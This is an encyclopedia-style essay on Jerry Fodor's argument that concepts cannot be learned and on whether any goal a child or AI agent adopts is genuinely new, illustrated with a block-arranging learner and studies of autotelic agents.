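# Fodor's puzzle of concept learning and whether any goal can be genuinely new

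## Concepts, hypotheses and goals

Fodor's puzzle of concept learning is a problem in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science about how anyone comes to have a new concept. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, from 1975 onwards, that a learner cannot acquire a concept by testing hypotheses unless it can already represent that concept. A similar question is whether a child or a machine that sets itself a goal nobody gave it has made something new or has selected one of the goals it could already represent.

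Children constantly set themselves such aims. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) mentions crossing the dining room without touching the floor. In one of its experiments with four- and five-year-olds, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral of tape and coloured dots on a carpet. When the experimenter asked 19 children to fetch the stickers, all of them went straight to the box. When she asked another 19 to play a game of getting the stickers, 12 took a harder way, and 11 of those followed the spiral. One child went round it five times. The instructions did not mention the spiral, although the experimenters had put it there for the children to find.

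Machines now do something similar. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each. Each agent was an ordinary coding assistant that moved a simulated body with text commands. The instructions gave no task or reward, though a file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored. One agent spent almost an hour spelling its name in cubes. Another built a monument, set eight cubes in a circle around it and hopped from one to the next all the way round without touching the ground, which is nearly the same as the dining-room game.

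One can describe these cases in two ways. The child may have made an aim that did not exist before, or may already have had the ideas of floor, touching and crossing, and picked out one of the many aims that those ideas allow. Watching the game does not settle which description is right. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a study of agents that run on language models, takes a modest view of the machine case. It considers agents whose implementation is bounded but whose behaviour looks unbounded, "so it appears they are choosing their own goals". Going beyond appearances requires an account of what an agent can represent.

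### Concepts and what one can build from them

A concept, as the word is used here, is a mental representation that can be part of many thoughts. DOG is part of the thought that the dog is asleep and also of the thought that somebody should feed the dog. (By convention, the names of concepts are in capitals.) The thought that birds fly, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, draws on a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Some philosophers instead use the word for an ability, such as telling cats from other things, or for an abstract meaning that exists whether or not anyone grasps it. But the mental-representation view is the default in cognitive science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), and Fodor held it.

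A theory of concepts bears on goals because people use concepts in desires as well as in beliefs. Laurence and Margolis (2002) point out in *Radical Concept Nativism* that a person who has the concept CHOCOLATE can think about chocolate, desire it and set about getting some.

A complex concept consists of other concepts. HUGE PILE OF CHOCOLATE, Laurence and Margolis's example, contains HUGE, PILE and CHOCOLATE. RED is a common candidate for a primitive concept, one that does not consist of other concepts. On the traditional view, to grasp BACHELOR is to grasp the definition "adult, unmarried male". ADULT may have a definition too, but definitions cannot go on forever, so there must be some primitive concepts that the thinker grasps in another way (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

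Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, call a concept primitive for a particular thinker if that thinker does not define it using other concepts, which is the sense used here. They warn that some computer scientists instead call any item with its own name "primitive", even if the name only abbreviates a longer expression.

The compositional closure of a set of primitives is everything one can build from them by given rules of combination. With RED, BLUE and "or", for example, the closure includes RED OR BLUE. Rule and Piantadosi take a richer example from a model of how children learn words. Its primitives include CAUSE, GO and UP, which combine to form LIFT, since x lifts y when x causes y to go up. The result of one combination can be used in the next, so a few primitives can have an infinite closure.

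Expressive power is the range of things a system of representation can express, given its primitives and rules. A system with the concept RED but no concepts related to weight can represent a block as red but not as heavy.

### A learner that arranges blocks

From here on, the example is a learner that arranges red and blue blocks on a table. It can think only with RED, BLUE, ON, identity, "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". ON applies to two blocks when the first rests directly on the second. The table does not count as a block. With identity, the learner can represent x and y as the same block or, by adding "not", as different blocks.

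Here is one goal that this learner can state: some red block is on a blue one. In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is some" and ∧ means "and", the goal is

∃x ∃y (RED(x) ∧ BLUE(y) ∧ ON(x, y)).

A goal depends as much on how its concepts are arranged as on which concepts it contains. Swapping RED and BLUE changes the goal from putting a red block on a blue one to putting a blue block on a red one.

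Another goal is that at least two red blocks are on blue ones:

∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ RED(x) ∧ RED(y) ∧ ∃z (BLUE(z) ∧ ON(x, z)) ∧ ∃z (BLUE(z) ∧ ON(y, z))).

The learner needs identity here, because without the clause x ≠ y, a single red block could be both x and y. The same device can express "at least three" or "at least ten", but the statement gets longer as the number grows.

The learner cannot state the goal that the heaviest block is at the bottom of the stack. Suppose two stacks have the same number of blocks and the same colours in the same order, but the heaviest block is at the bottom of one and at the top of the other. Their ON relations also match, so every statement in the learner's closure, however long, is either true of both stacks or false of both.

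A new word would not help either if it only abbreviates. Suppose the learner adopts CAP as a short name for "red and on a blue block". Its thoughts become shorter, and perhaps easier to work with, but it can still state only what it could state before.

A real system comes close to this example. Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built DECSTR, a program that controls a simulated robot arm with three blocks in front of it. They gave it two relations, "close" and "above". Closeness works the same in both directions, so three blocks yield three yes-or-no questions about it. Order matters for "above", so it yields six. The nine answers describe any arrangement and allow 2⁹ = 512 possible descriptions, but the agent can physically reach only 35 of them. Some descriptions are impossible, such as one in which two blocks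 are each above the other.

### Goals, goal spaces and final ends

A goal is a condition that an agent tries to bring about, with some way of telling whether it has been met. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. One of their examples is "find a red object or a wooden one". For the block learner, z could be the statement that some red block is on a blue one, and R could return 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

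The test of whether a goal has been met is an essential part of the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. The condition that would satisfy her specifies more than the word "tea" does, such as whether she has to drink the tea or just own it, and whether next year would be soon enough. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) makes the test explicit by representing each goal as a small program that scores a record of what somebody did. Programs suit the odd goals that people adopt. One of the paper's examples is Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket car park. A program for that goal would have to keep track of which spaces he had already used. Programs also suit goals with parts in common, such as those of throwing games, many of which involve a ball leaving the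 hand, hitting something and landing somewhere.

A goal and a belief can have the same content and use the same concepts. The block learner may believe that some red block is on a blue one, or have this as its goal. If no red block is on a blue one, the belief is false and the learner should give it up, whereas the goal gives it a reason to move the blocks.

A goal space is the set of goals that an agent's machinery can represent and select. DECSTR selects goals only from the arrangements it has already come across, so its list of available goals starts empty and grows towards 35, but it represents those goals using nine questions that are fixed from the start. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives a mathematical version of an agent that chooses its own goals. In the simplest case, the agent picks a goal state from the set of states in the task and receives a reward of 1 in that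 state and 0 in every other. A goal can also be in the goal space but out of practical reach. *HERAKLES* (2025), which concerns agents that build complicated skills out of simpler ones, points out that parts of a goal space can stay out of reach with any realistic amount of training if the agent has to learn each goal separately.

A final end is something an agent seeks for its own sake and not as a means to something else. If the learner puts a blue block in the middle of the table only so that it can put a red block on top, and wants the red block there for no further reason, then the blue block's position is a means and having the red block on the blue one is a final end. The same thing can be both a means and a final end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

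One aim can also be an instance of another. Somebody who wants to be civil may want, for that reason, not to shout at a drunk in the street. Not shouting is itself a way of being civil, rather than a means to being civil later. This complicates the island case, because an agent whose workspace file describes it as curious may spell its name as an end in itself or as one way of being curious. Cloos and colleagues describe what the agents did but do not identify the mechanism behind it, so both explanations remain possible.

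An autotelic agent, such as DECSTR, is an artificial agent built to generate and pursue its own goals. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". The block learner would become autotelic if somebody added a routine that picked statements from its closure and tried to make them true. Calling an agent autotelic does not establish that its goals are new, and "new" can mean several things here. *HERAKLES* defines an autotelic agent as one that can "select, generate, or discover goals" by itself, which includes an agent that only selects them.

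### Learning by testing hypotheses

Hypothesis testing is learning by framing candidate answers and keeping those that the evidence supports. Laurence and Margolis describe the kind of experiment Fodor had in mind. A person sorts cards according to whether they are "flurg", a made-up word, and after each card the experimenter tells her whether she was right. She might first guess that flurg cards are the ones with circles. She drops that guess when a red circle turns out not to be flurg, and eventually decides that flurg cards are the green ones. The hypothesis space is the set of all candidate answers a learner could frame.

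The block learner can do the same with numbers. Suppose a teacher calls some of the blocks "daxes", and the learner can frame only two hypotheses for this task. The first is that a block is a dax exactly when it is red. The second is that a block is a dax exactly when it is red or on something. The learner gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4.

The teacher now points to a blue block on top of another block and calls it a dax. The learner revises the probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If daxes are red, a blue dax is impossible, so the first product is 0.6 × 0 = 0. If daxes are red or on something, the observation has some probability p greater than zero, so the second product is 0.4p. After rescaling, "daxes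 are red" has probability 0 and "daxes are red or on something" has probability 0.4p ÷ 0.4p = 1, whatever the value of p.

The learner is now certain, but only because it has no other candidate left. "Daxes are on something" fits the blue dax just as well but gets no probability, because it was never in the hypothesis space. More evidence would not add it. If the teacher next called a blue block on the bare table a dax, both of the learner's hypotheses would be false, both products would be zero, and Bayes' rule could not rescale them to sum to one. The learner could notice that something had gone wrong, but the rule would not give it a new hypothesis to try.

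Most models of this kind have a larger hypothesis space. They spread probability over the compositional closure of the primitives, usually giving more to short hypotheses than to long ones. Rule and Piantadosi note that such a learner need not hold the whole space in mind at once, because many programs generate candidates by sampling as they go. The larger space includes "daxes are on something", whose probability might start at 0.001 and rise close to 1 after the learner sees enough daxes of the right kind. But Rule and Piantadosi add that updating only moves probability among the hypotheses already in the space. "Daxes are heavy" is not among them, because no combination of RED, BLUE, ON and the other primitives expresses it, so it gets no probability whatever the learner observes.

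## Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

The block learner can never come to believe that daxes are heavy, because it cannot state the hypothesis. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people are in the same position, because they learn by testing hypotheses and can test only those they can already state. This version of the argument applies to primitive concepts. In 1981 Fodor added that nearly every concept with a word of its own is primitive, and in 2008 he concluded that nobody can learn complex concepts either.

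### Primitive concepts and the limits of hypothesis testing

For Fodor, learning is a rational process in which experience gives the learner evidence for what she ends up thinking. If a blow to the head left a person with a new concept, she would have acquired it without learning it. Hypothesis testing was the only kind of theory he knew of that treated concept learning as a rational process, and in 1975 he wrote that no other kind even seemed conceivable.

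Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, states the hypothesis that such a learner has to confirm: "x is a C if and only if x is an F", where C is the concept she is trying to learn and F is some property. In the card-sorting experiment, the person settles on the hypothesis that a card is flurg if and only if it is green. She needs the concept GREEN to frame this hypothesis, and also to use the evidence, because a green card supports the hypothesis only if she notices that it is green. So if FLURG is the same concept as GREEN, she had it before she saw the first card, and has learned only that "flurg" is a word for it.

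Laurence and Margolis explain that if the flurg cards were instead the ones that are green or square, the learner could notice that one flurg card is green and another is square. She could then combine the two concepts to frame the hypothesis. In 1975 Fodor accepted this as a way of learning a complex concept. But a primitive concept has no parts to combine, so the learner must already have the whole concept to frame the hypothesis by which she would learn it.

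So hypothesis testing cannot increase a learner's expressive power. Every hypothesis the learner frames can be composed from the primitives it started with, and so can every concept it gets by confirming one. Fodor used this point against the psychologist Jean Piaget at Piaget's 1975 debate with the linguist Noam Chomsky. Piaget held that children pass through stages of thought, each with a stronger logic than the one before. Fodor asked how a child whose logic has only "and", "or" and "not" could learn one that also has "all" and "some".

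The blocks show why this is hard. Suppose the learner lacks "all" and "some" but has a name for each of the three blocks on the table, a, b and c. When the teacher says "some block is red", the learner may guess that this means "a is red or b is red or c is red", which fits every case so far. Then the teacher adds a fourth block, which is the only red one, and repeats the sentence. The learner can add d to its list, but the list will fail again if a fifth block is the only red one. The hypothesis that works for any number of blocks is that the sentence is true when some block is red, but the learner needs the concept SOME to form it.

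The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014) rejects the conclusion and holds that children do arrive at systems of representation more powerful than the ones they started from. Fodor did not think he had discovered anything new. In the transcript of a Cognitive Science Society symposium, *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he remarks that empiricists from about Locke onwards made much the same argument and took its conclusion to be obvious. If the only primitive concepts are sensory ones, such as RED, as these empiricists thought, it is not very surprising that people do not learn them.

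### Words without definitions

The argument becomes startling only if there are a great many primitive concepts, and in 1981 Fodor tried to show that there are. He focused on concepts expressed by a single word, such as XYLOPHONE, GRANDMOTHER, CIGAR and ELECTRON. An empiricist who thinks people learn these concepts has to say what simpler concepts they consist of, and Fodor thought this was impossible for nearly all of them.

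Fodor's most detailed example is the verb "paint", which Laurence and Margolis follow through several attempts at a definition. The first is that to paint something is to cover it with paint. But if a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, neither the factory nor the explosion has painted them. The second requires an agent to do the covering, but somebody who kicks over a bucket and covers her new shoes with paint has not painted them. The third requires the agent to cover the surface intentionally. Michelangelo did this to the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, which is different from painting the ceiling. The fourth requires covering the surface to be the agent's main intention. When Michelangelo dipped his brush, his main intention at that moment was to cover its tip with paint, but he was not painting the brush. Fodor gave up at this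 point, even though all these definitions use the noun "paint", which makes the verb considerably easier to define.

Laurence and Margolis suggest that some of the counterexamples may be weaker than they look. "Michelangelo painted his brush" sounds odd, but it may be true and odd only because it is pointless to say. Fodor could also point to a longer record of failure, since philosophers have tried for centuries to define JUSTICE and KNOWLEDGE without agreeing.

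Fodor also had some experimental evidence. If BACHELOR contains the concepts NOT and MARRIED, then any sentence with the word "bachelor" contains a hidden negation, and people generally find negations harder to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes how Fodor and his colleagues tested this with a sentence to the effect that if nearly all the men in a room are bachelors, few of them have spouses. People seemed to understand it more easily than versions with "not married" or "unmarried". Fodor concluded that they do not unpack "bachelor" into a definition when they hear it. Other researchers have explained the result differently, and it bears more directly on how people use the concept than on how they got it. A person might have assembled BACHELOR from parts as a child and handled it as a single unit ever since, as the block learner might handle CAP.

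Many psychologists had already given up on definitions and thought that the concept expressed by a single word consists of a prototype, a set of features that its instances tend to have. Fodor replied that prototypes do not combine the way concepts do. Anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH can think about pet fish. But the prototypical pet is something like a dog and the prototypical fish is something like a trout, and we cannot work out from these that the prototypical pet fish is a goldfish. Some complex concepts have no prototype, such as Fodor's example GRANDMOTHERS MOST OF WHOSE GRANDCHILDREN ARE MARRIED TO DENTISTS.

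Fodor later used BROWN COW to make a related point against theories that identify a concept with the inferences people draw from it. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from BROWN COW, but need not infer it from BROWN or COW. If the meaning of BROWN COW comes entirely from the meanings of its parts, then the inference to danger cannot be part of that meaning.

Having rejected definitions and prototypes, Fodor concluded that most word-sized concepts have no parts and therefore must be innate rather than learned. Laurence and Margolis work out how many innate concepts this would require. An ordinary adult knows at least 60,000 words, and Fodor put the number in the Oxford English Dictionary at about half a million. Even that would be too low, because people keep coining words for new things, such as "modem", and on this view the concepts for those were innate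 too.

The strength of this version depends on the evidence about definitions, which several people who accept Fodor's reasoning dispute. The linguist Ray Jackendoff endorses the logic of the argument "unconditionally" but thinks that word-sized concepts do have parts. At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that infants start with about sixteen primitives, mostly about space and motion. On her account, a baby's first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. If Mandler is right, there may be far fewer innate concepts than Fodor supposed. But a baby who combines sixteen primitives can still form only the concepts in their closure, so the limit on expressive power remains.

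In the published discussion from the debate with Piaget, Fodor himself suggested that the argument might really show that there is a kind of learning so unlike the familiar ones that nobody yet knows what it would be like. Laurence and Margolis point out that in the 1981 version he gave no principled reason why a concept's parts must add up to a definition, and said only that there were no serious alternatives.

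### Complex concepts

In *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008), Fodor accused himself of "a failure of nerve" for having exempted complex concepts from his argument. Margolis and Laurence quote the new version of the argument at length in *Learning Matters* (2011). It uses the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and goes roughly as follows.

1. To learn a concept C is to confirm a hypothesis about which things C applies to.
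2. Suppose that C is GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. The learner then has to confirm that the C things are the ones that are green or triangular.
3. To confirm this, she has to think of things as green or triangular.
4. Anyone who can think of things as green or triangular already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR.
5. So she has C before she confirms the hypothesis, and confirming it cannot be how she acquires C.
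6. The same reasoning works for any other concept. So nobody can learn any concept, whether primitive or complex.

This version of the argument applies even if words have definitions. Fodor had made the point at the 2005 symposium, using the concept BACHELOR as his example. Suppose a bachelor is just an unmarried man. A learner who wonders whether "bachelor" means "unmarried man" is already thinking about unmarried men, so she already has the concept.

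Step 4 depends on what it is to have a concept. Psychologists often test whether someone has a concept by asking her to sort things, and Fodor complained that they had come to treat being able to sort as all there is to having the concept. He thought this was backwards, because people sort things by thinking about them. They can also think about things they cannot sort, as when someone worries about forged banknotes without being able to tell them from real ones.

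Margolis and Laurence dispute step 5 with the example of a dancer who misses the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight figures in a set order. She watches the other students, forms an idea of the sequence, finds mistakes in it and watches again. Eventually she realises she has left out only one figure, just before the final turn. She is now sure what the dance is but has not yet thought through the whole corrected sequence. When she does, she forms the complex concept for the first time, after gathering all her evidence. In a variation, she forms the concept first and then watches once more to check it. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning takes time and can include both forming a concept and checking it.

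In this example, it is ambiguous to say that the dancer "already" had the concept. She always had concepts of the separate figures and of one thing following another, so she could in principle have put this sequence together years before, but she had not. Fodor's argument shows that she must have the concept by the time she tests it, but she could have formed it a moment earlier in response to what she saw. The philosopher Michael Deigan has found a gap in Fodor's circularity argument at about this point, and other critics question Fodor's account of what it takes to possess a concept.

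Margolis and Laurence also deny step 1. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time will probably form the concept BLACK SWAN on the spot, without testing any hypothesis. A student can get the concept of a valid argument from a teacher's definition. Neither concept arrives by luck, as it would with a blow to the head, because perception and language normally give people concepts that suit their surroundings. These seem to be good reasons to reject the 2008 conclusion, but they don't explain how the block learner that lacks HEAVY could acquire it, since the person who saw the swan already had BLACK and SWAN.

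### Triggering and acquisition without learning

In 1981, Fodor held that most word-sized concepts are innate but that experience has to trigger them. In some cases, he had written in 1975, this takes only "opening one's eyes and looking". The experience makes the concept available without being evidence for anything. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, mentions a possible source of the idea. Fodor's first wife recalled that during his year at Oxford he went to lectures by Niko Tinbergen, who studied built-in responses in animals. In the best-known example of such a response, a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, whether a goose or a person. The sight triggers this behavior without giving the gosling a reason for it.

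In his 1998 book *Concepts*, Fodor discussed a problem with triggering, using the example of DOORKNOB. If the relation between a trigger and the concept it releases can be arbitrary, there is no reason for people to get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes. Hypothesis testing would explain the connection, since doorknobs are the best evidence about what doorknobs are, but Fodor had ruled out hypothesis testing for primitive concepts.

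By then Fodor was also less sure that concepts had to be innate to be triggered. Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, quotes his concession that for people to acquire RED, "all that needs to be innate is the sensorium", meaning the sensory system. An innate mechanism that produces a concept is different from an innate concept, and Japola-DesVergnes argues that Fodor had earlier inferred the second from the first without justification. Cowie, in *Mad Dog Nativism*, reads the 1998 book as a retraction of radical concept nativism. In 2008 Fodor allowed that there might be no innate concepts.

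In 2008, Fodor proposed a two-stage process. A child who meets a number of dogs first learns a stereotype, which is a summary of typical features such as four legs, fur and a bark. Fodor counted this as learning. The stereotype is not yet the concept DOG, because stereotypes, like prototypes, do not combine as concepts do. But once the child has the stereotype, her brain moves into a state in which she can think about dogs as such. Fodor thought this second stage involved no reasoning and was for neuroscience to explain. The proposal helps explain why people get the concept DOORKNOB from meeting doorknobs, since they build their stereotype from the doorknobs they meet. It explains very little about how the brain gets from the stereotype to the concept.

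Critics doubt that acquiring a concept is as unreasoned as this. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people do not generally acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but objects that the experiences involved are not arbitrary and that the mind does process them. Laurence and Margolis give a fuller alternative based on Fodor's own theory of meaning, which holds that a mental symbol means dog if dogs cause it in the right way. A child can start with a symbol that means nothing and connect it to information about how dogs look and move, and to the assumption that dogs share some hidden nature. Once dogs cause the symbol in the right way, she has the concept DOG, and it is primitive. They call this learning because the result reflects what the child has experienced.

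Cain accepts that somebody could in principle learn a primitive concept like this but doubts that children do, because he thinks "some hidden nature" is too vague. If intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals made a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk, Cain thinks it would not be milk, because being milk depends on where a liquid comes from and what it is for. A child who points at a glass of milk and assumes that it has a hidden nature has not settled whether she means its chemistry or its origin.

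Whether or not this process counts as learning, it gives the child a new primitive concept, and so it can increase her expressive power. Fodor's argument does not rule this out. If an engineer gave the block learner a set of scales and a symbol that responded to their readings, the learner could acquire HEAVY without forming any hypothesis about weight.

### Putnam's objection

Many philosophers have thought the conclusion too absurd to need a detailed answer. Hilary Putnam, who had supervised Fodor's doctorate, replied to it in a few lines in 1988. He wrote that evolution could not have given people an innate stock of concepts that included CARBURETOR and BUREAUCRAT, because it "would have had to be able to anticipate" every future physical and cultural environment, and it obviously could not.

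Putnam is surely right that natural selection did not equip anyone with the concept of a carburettor, but Laurence and Margolis object that this does not show which of Fodor's premises is false. They compare Fodor's argument to Zeno's paradoxes of motion. People who read Zeno still believe that motion is possible, but it took a great deal of work to find the error in his reasoning.

To complete Putnam's objection, one has to explain how people get the concept CARBURETOR, and this raises Fodor's questions again. If the concept is complex and evolution had to supply only its parts, someone needs to say what the parts are, and the attempts to define "paint" suggest that this will be hard. If it is primitive and learned, someone needs to explain how people learn it without using it in a hypothesis. People might also acquire it without learning it and without its being innate, but that was Fodor's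 own position by 2008, and Putnam's objection does not apply to it.

Other quick replies have similar trouble. Patricia Churchland thought the conclusion discredited Fodor's larger theory that people think in an inner language. Laurence and Margolis answer that none of the premises mentions an inner language, and that many empiricists have believed in one. Jerry Samet and Owen Flanagan pointed out that a person can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal, or learn to swing a golf club, without testing hypotheses. Samet added that people catch colds, which they neither learn nor have innately. These examples suggest that there are other ways of acquiring things, but leave it unclear how anyone could acquire a concept in such a way. Laurence and Margolis also show that the 1981 argument does not need hypothesis testing. It needs only the premises that people either construct a concept from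 primitives or have it innately, and that most word-sized concepts have no parts.

### The paradox in Plato's *Meno*

Fodor's puzzle resembles a much older one. In Plato's dialogue, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he does not know what it is. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that nobody can inquire into what he already knows, since he has no need to, or into what he does not know, since he does not know what to look for. Like Fodor in 1981, Plato holds that the answer was in the mind all along. Socrates asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square must be for it to have twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy tries four feet, which gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. With some prompting, he sees that the side must be as long as the diagonal of the original square. Socrates takes this to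 mean that the boy has recollected something he knew before he was born.

A common reply to Meno is that people can know enough about a thing to look for it without knowing which thing it is. The boy could tell that four feet and three feet were wrong because he understood from the start what it would be for one square to be twice the size of another. This reply does not work against Fodor, whose puzzle is about the concepts a person needs to understand such a question. The boy had those concepts, but the block learner lacks HEAVY, so it cannot even ask whether the daxes are the heavy blocks.

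## The same argument applied to goals

Fodor's argument was about concepts, but one can extend it to goals. The block learner has no concept of weight, so it cannot set itself the goal of putting the heaviest block at the bottom of a stack.

1. To adopt a goal, a learner must represent what would count as achieving it.
2. Whatever a learner represents, it composes from means of representation that it already has.
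3. So the learner could already represent every goal that it adopts.
4. A goal that the learner could already represent is not genuinely new.

If this is right, nobody ever adopts a genuinely new goal. The child who went round the spiral five times merely picked one of the many goals they could already represent. Premise 3 follows from the first two, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4.

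Premise 3 does not say that the learner had thought of the goal before. Until today, the block learner may never have considered the goal that no block rests on a block of its own colour. But it could have put that goal together at any time from ON, RED, BLUE, "no" and "and", just as the dancer could have put together the figures of Maxwell's Rant years before she did. ("No" is "not" combined with "some".)

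Premise 2 comes from Fodor unchanged. There is some evidence that people build goals out of old material: *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews studies in which people often reused and recombined goals they had pursued before. But "often" is much weaker than the "whatever" in premise 2. Most replies to Fodor object to this premise, and four of these replies have their own sections: "Carey's reply: symbols learned before their meanings", "The reply from representation learning in neural networks", "The reply from random search" and "The reply from universal computation and degrees of possession".

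### James on voluntary movement

The American psychologist William James made an early case for something like premise 1 in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James argued that in a voluntary act the agent foresees what she is going to do, and that nobody can foresee a kind of movement she has never experienced. He concluded that nobody can make a kind of movement voluntarily the first time. It has to happen first by reflex, instinct or chance, and leave a memory of what it was like, before the agent can aim at it.

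James gives the example of a small child who was standing with him at a railway station when an express train thundered through. The child started, gasped, turned pale, burst into tears, then ran to James and hid his face. James had no doubt that the child was almost as astonished by his own behaviour as by the train. James concluded that a stock of remembered movements is "the first prerequisite of the voluntary life".

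These memories include how a movement feels in the muscles and joints, and how it looks or sounds. James thought people also need such sensations to guide a movement once it has begun. He cites Professor Strümpell's description of a boy who could feel almost nothing and relied on one eye and one ear. The boy could guide his hand by watching it. He could also raise his arm when asked with his eyes shut, but after a minute or two it began to sink, and he still insisted that he could keep it up. In terms of the definition of a goal, he could represent the condition he was trying to bring about, but with his eyes shut he could not tell whether he had met it.

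James's claim applies to simple movements, not to every complicated thing that people do. *William James* (2012), a blog post summarising his article "What the Will Effects", explains that he did not think a murderer must first have committed a murder involuntarily. The murderer must only have made the simpler movements that a murder consists of, such as crouching, springing and stabbing. This distinction between simple movements and complicated acts is very close to the one between primitive and complex concepts. On James's view, a person can combine old movements into an act she has never performed, but she cannot will a new elementary movement.

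But James would not have accepted the whole argument about goals, because he thought the stock of ideas grows. "We learn all our possibilities by the way of experience", he wrote. A baby who has never sneezed cannot try to sneeze, but after her first sneeze she has some idea of what to try for, and she did not compose it from other ideas. James also rejected the old principle that an effect must be contained in its cause, and pointed out that reflex movements do not resemble the things that set them off.

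A defender of the argument can accept that the sneeze gave the baby the idea of sneezing, since she already had the idea when she later adopted sneezing as a goal. But then "already" in premise 2 can only mean "just before the learner adopts the goal", not "from birth". The argument would allow a person to have goals at forty that she could not have represented at four, as long as something other than adopting those goals had given her the ideas they require in the meantime.

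### Goals as encodings with a test

Researchers who build learning machines usually make premise 1 part of the definition of a goal. Colas and colleagues define a goal as an encoding together with a function that measures progress. They adapted this definition from psychologists who hold that a goal is a mental representation of something in the future that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Molinaro and Collins define goals in much the same way.

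These definitions fit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard version with several goals, engineers list the goals in advance and supply the test for each one, so the program clearly does not invent goals. Colas and colleagues are more interested in programs that have to learn their own encodings and tests. The question for these programs is whether what they learn goes beyond what they could already represent.

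A definition cannot prove that everything worth calling a goal has an encoding and a test. Before considering cases that seem to lack them, we examine how much of Fodor's argument applies to goals.

### Goals are not hypotheses

Fodor's 2008 argument starts from the premise that learning a concept means confirming a hypothesis about what it applies to. Adopting a goal doesn't involve confirming a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands.

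The block learner could apply Bayes' rule to its hypotheses about daxes because they could be true or false, whereas the goal "Put a red block on a blue one" is neither. A teacher can tell the learner that it is wrong about daxes, but she can't tell it that its goal is false, only that the goal is bad in some other way, such as dull or dangerous.

Evidence does affect which means people choose. According to the encyclopedia, if someone wants one thing and comes to believe that another would make it more likely, she will normally come to want the second thing too. But here the evidence supports her belief that the second thing would make the first more likely, without confirming the goal.

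The charge of circularity does not apply to goals, because a learner can acquire a goal without testing it. The argument from expressive power still applies, because a learner can adopt only the goals it can represent. If it can represent only what it can compose from its primitives, then all its goals must be composed from those primitives.

The argument about goals is harder to answer than Fodor's in one respect, because it assumes nothing about how the learner chooses. Margolis and Laurence answered Fodor by pointing out that people often form a concept, such as BLACK SWAN, without testing a hypothesis, but that reply does not help here. The block learner could reason its way to a goal, throw dice or copy a neighbour, and the argument would still apply. Even copying seems to need representation, since Molinaro and Collins note that a person has to infer someone's goal from their actions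 in order to adopt it.

The argument about goals also has a weaker conclusion than Fodor's. It leaves open whether any primitives are innate and how many there are. It applies to combinations of primitives whether infants start with about sixteen, as Mandler holds, or hundreds of thousands, as Fodor held in 1981.

### Goals set by description

A person can aim at something without knowing what it is. A child in front of a panel of switches may want to do whatever turns on the light. Suppose she tries everything else and then finds that she has to hold down two switches at once. She was looking for that action, although she did not have it in mind when she started.

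This does not refute premise 1, which requires only that she represent what would count as success, and she could represent the light being on. Holding down two switches became a goal later, when she had found out that it worked and could represent that too.

The case is harder when the description picks out something the learner cannot represent in any other way. Suppose an engineer gives the block learner a smile detector, and its teacher smiles only when the heaviest block is at the bottom. The learner can now aim for whatever arrangement makes the teacher smile. If it tries enough arrangements, it will put the heaviest block at the bottom without having the concept HEAVY.

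The teacher could test whether the learner has acquired the goal of putting the heaviest block at the bottom by starting to smile at stacks with the lightest block at the bottom instead. The learner would rearrange its blocks to get the smile, which suggests that the smile was its goal all along. Its goal might instead be to produce whatever she used to smile at, but once her smiles stopped being a guide, it could not tell whether it had succeeded, as a goal requires.

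People often cannot say in advance everything that would count as getting what they want. In the encyclopedia's example, Nora wants a cup of tea, but she might protest that she had not got what she wanted if it turned out to be very stale or laced with arsenic. It would be odd to claim that she had ruled out arsenic when she put the kettle on. The defender of premise 1 has to say that Nora's test consists partly of what she would reject if it came up. This is plausible, but it weakens the meaning of "represent" a good deal, since she may not have applied the concept ARSENIC to her tea until she saw the problem.

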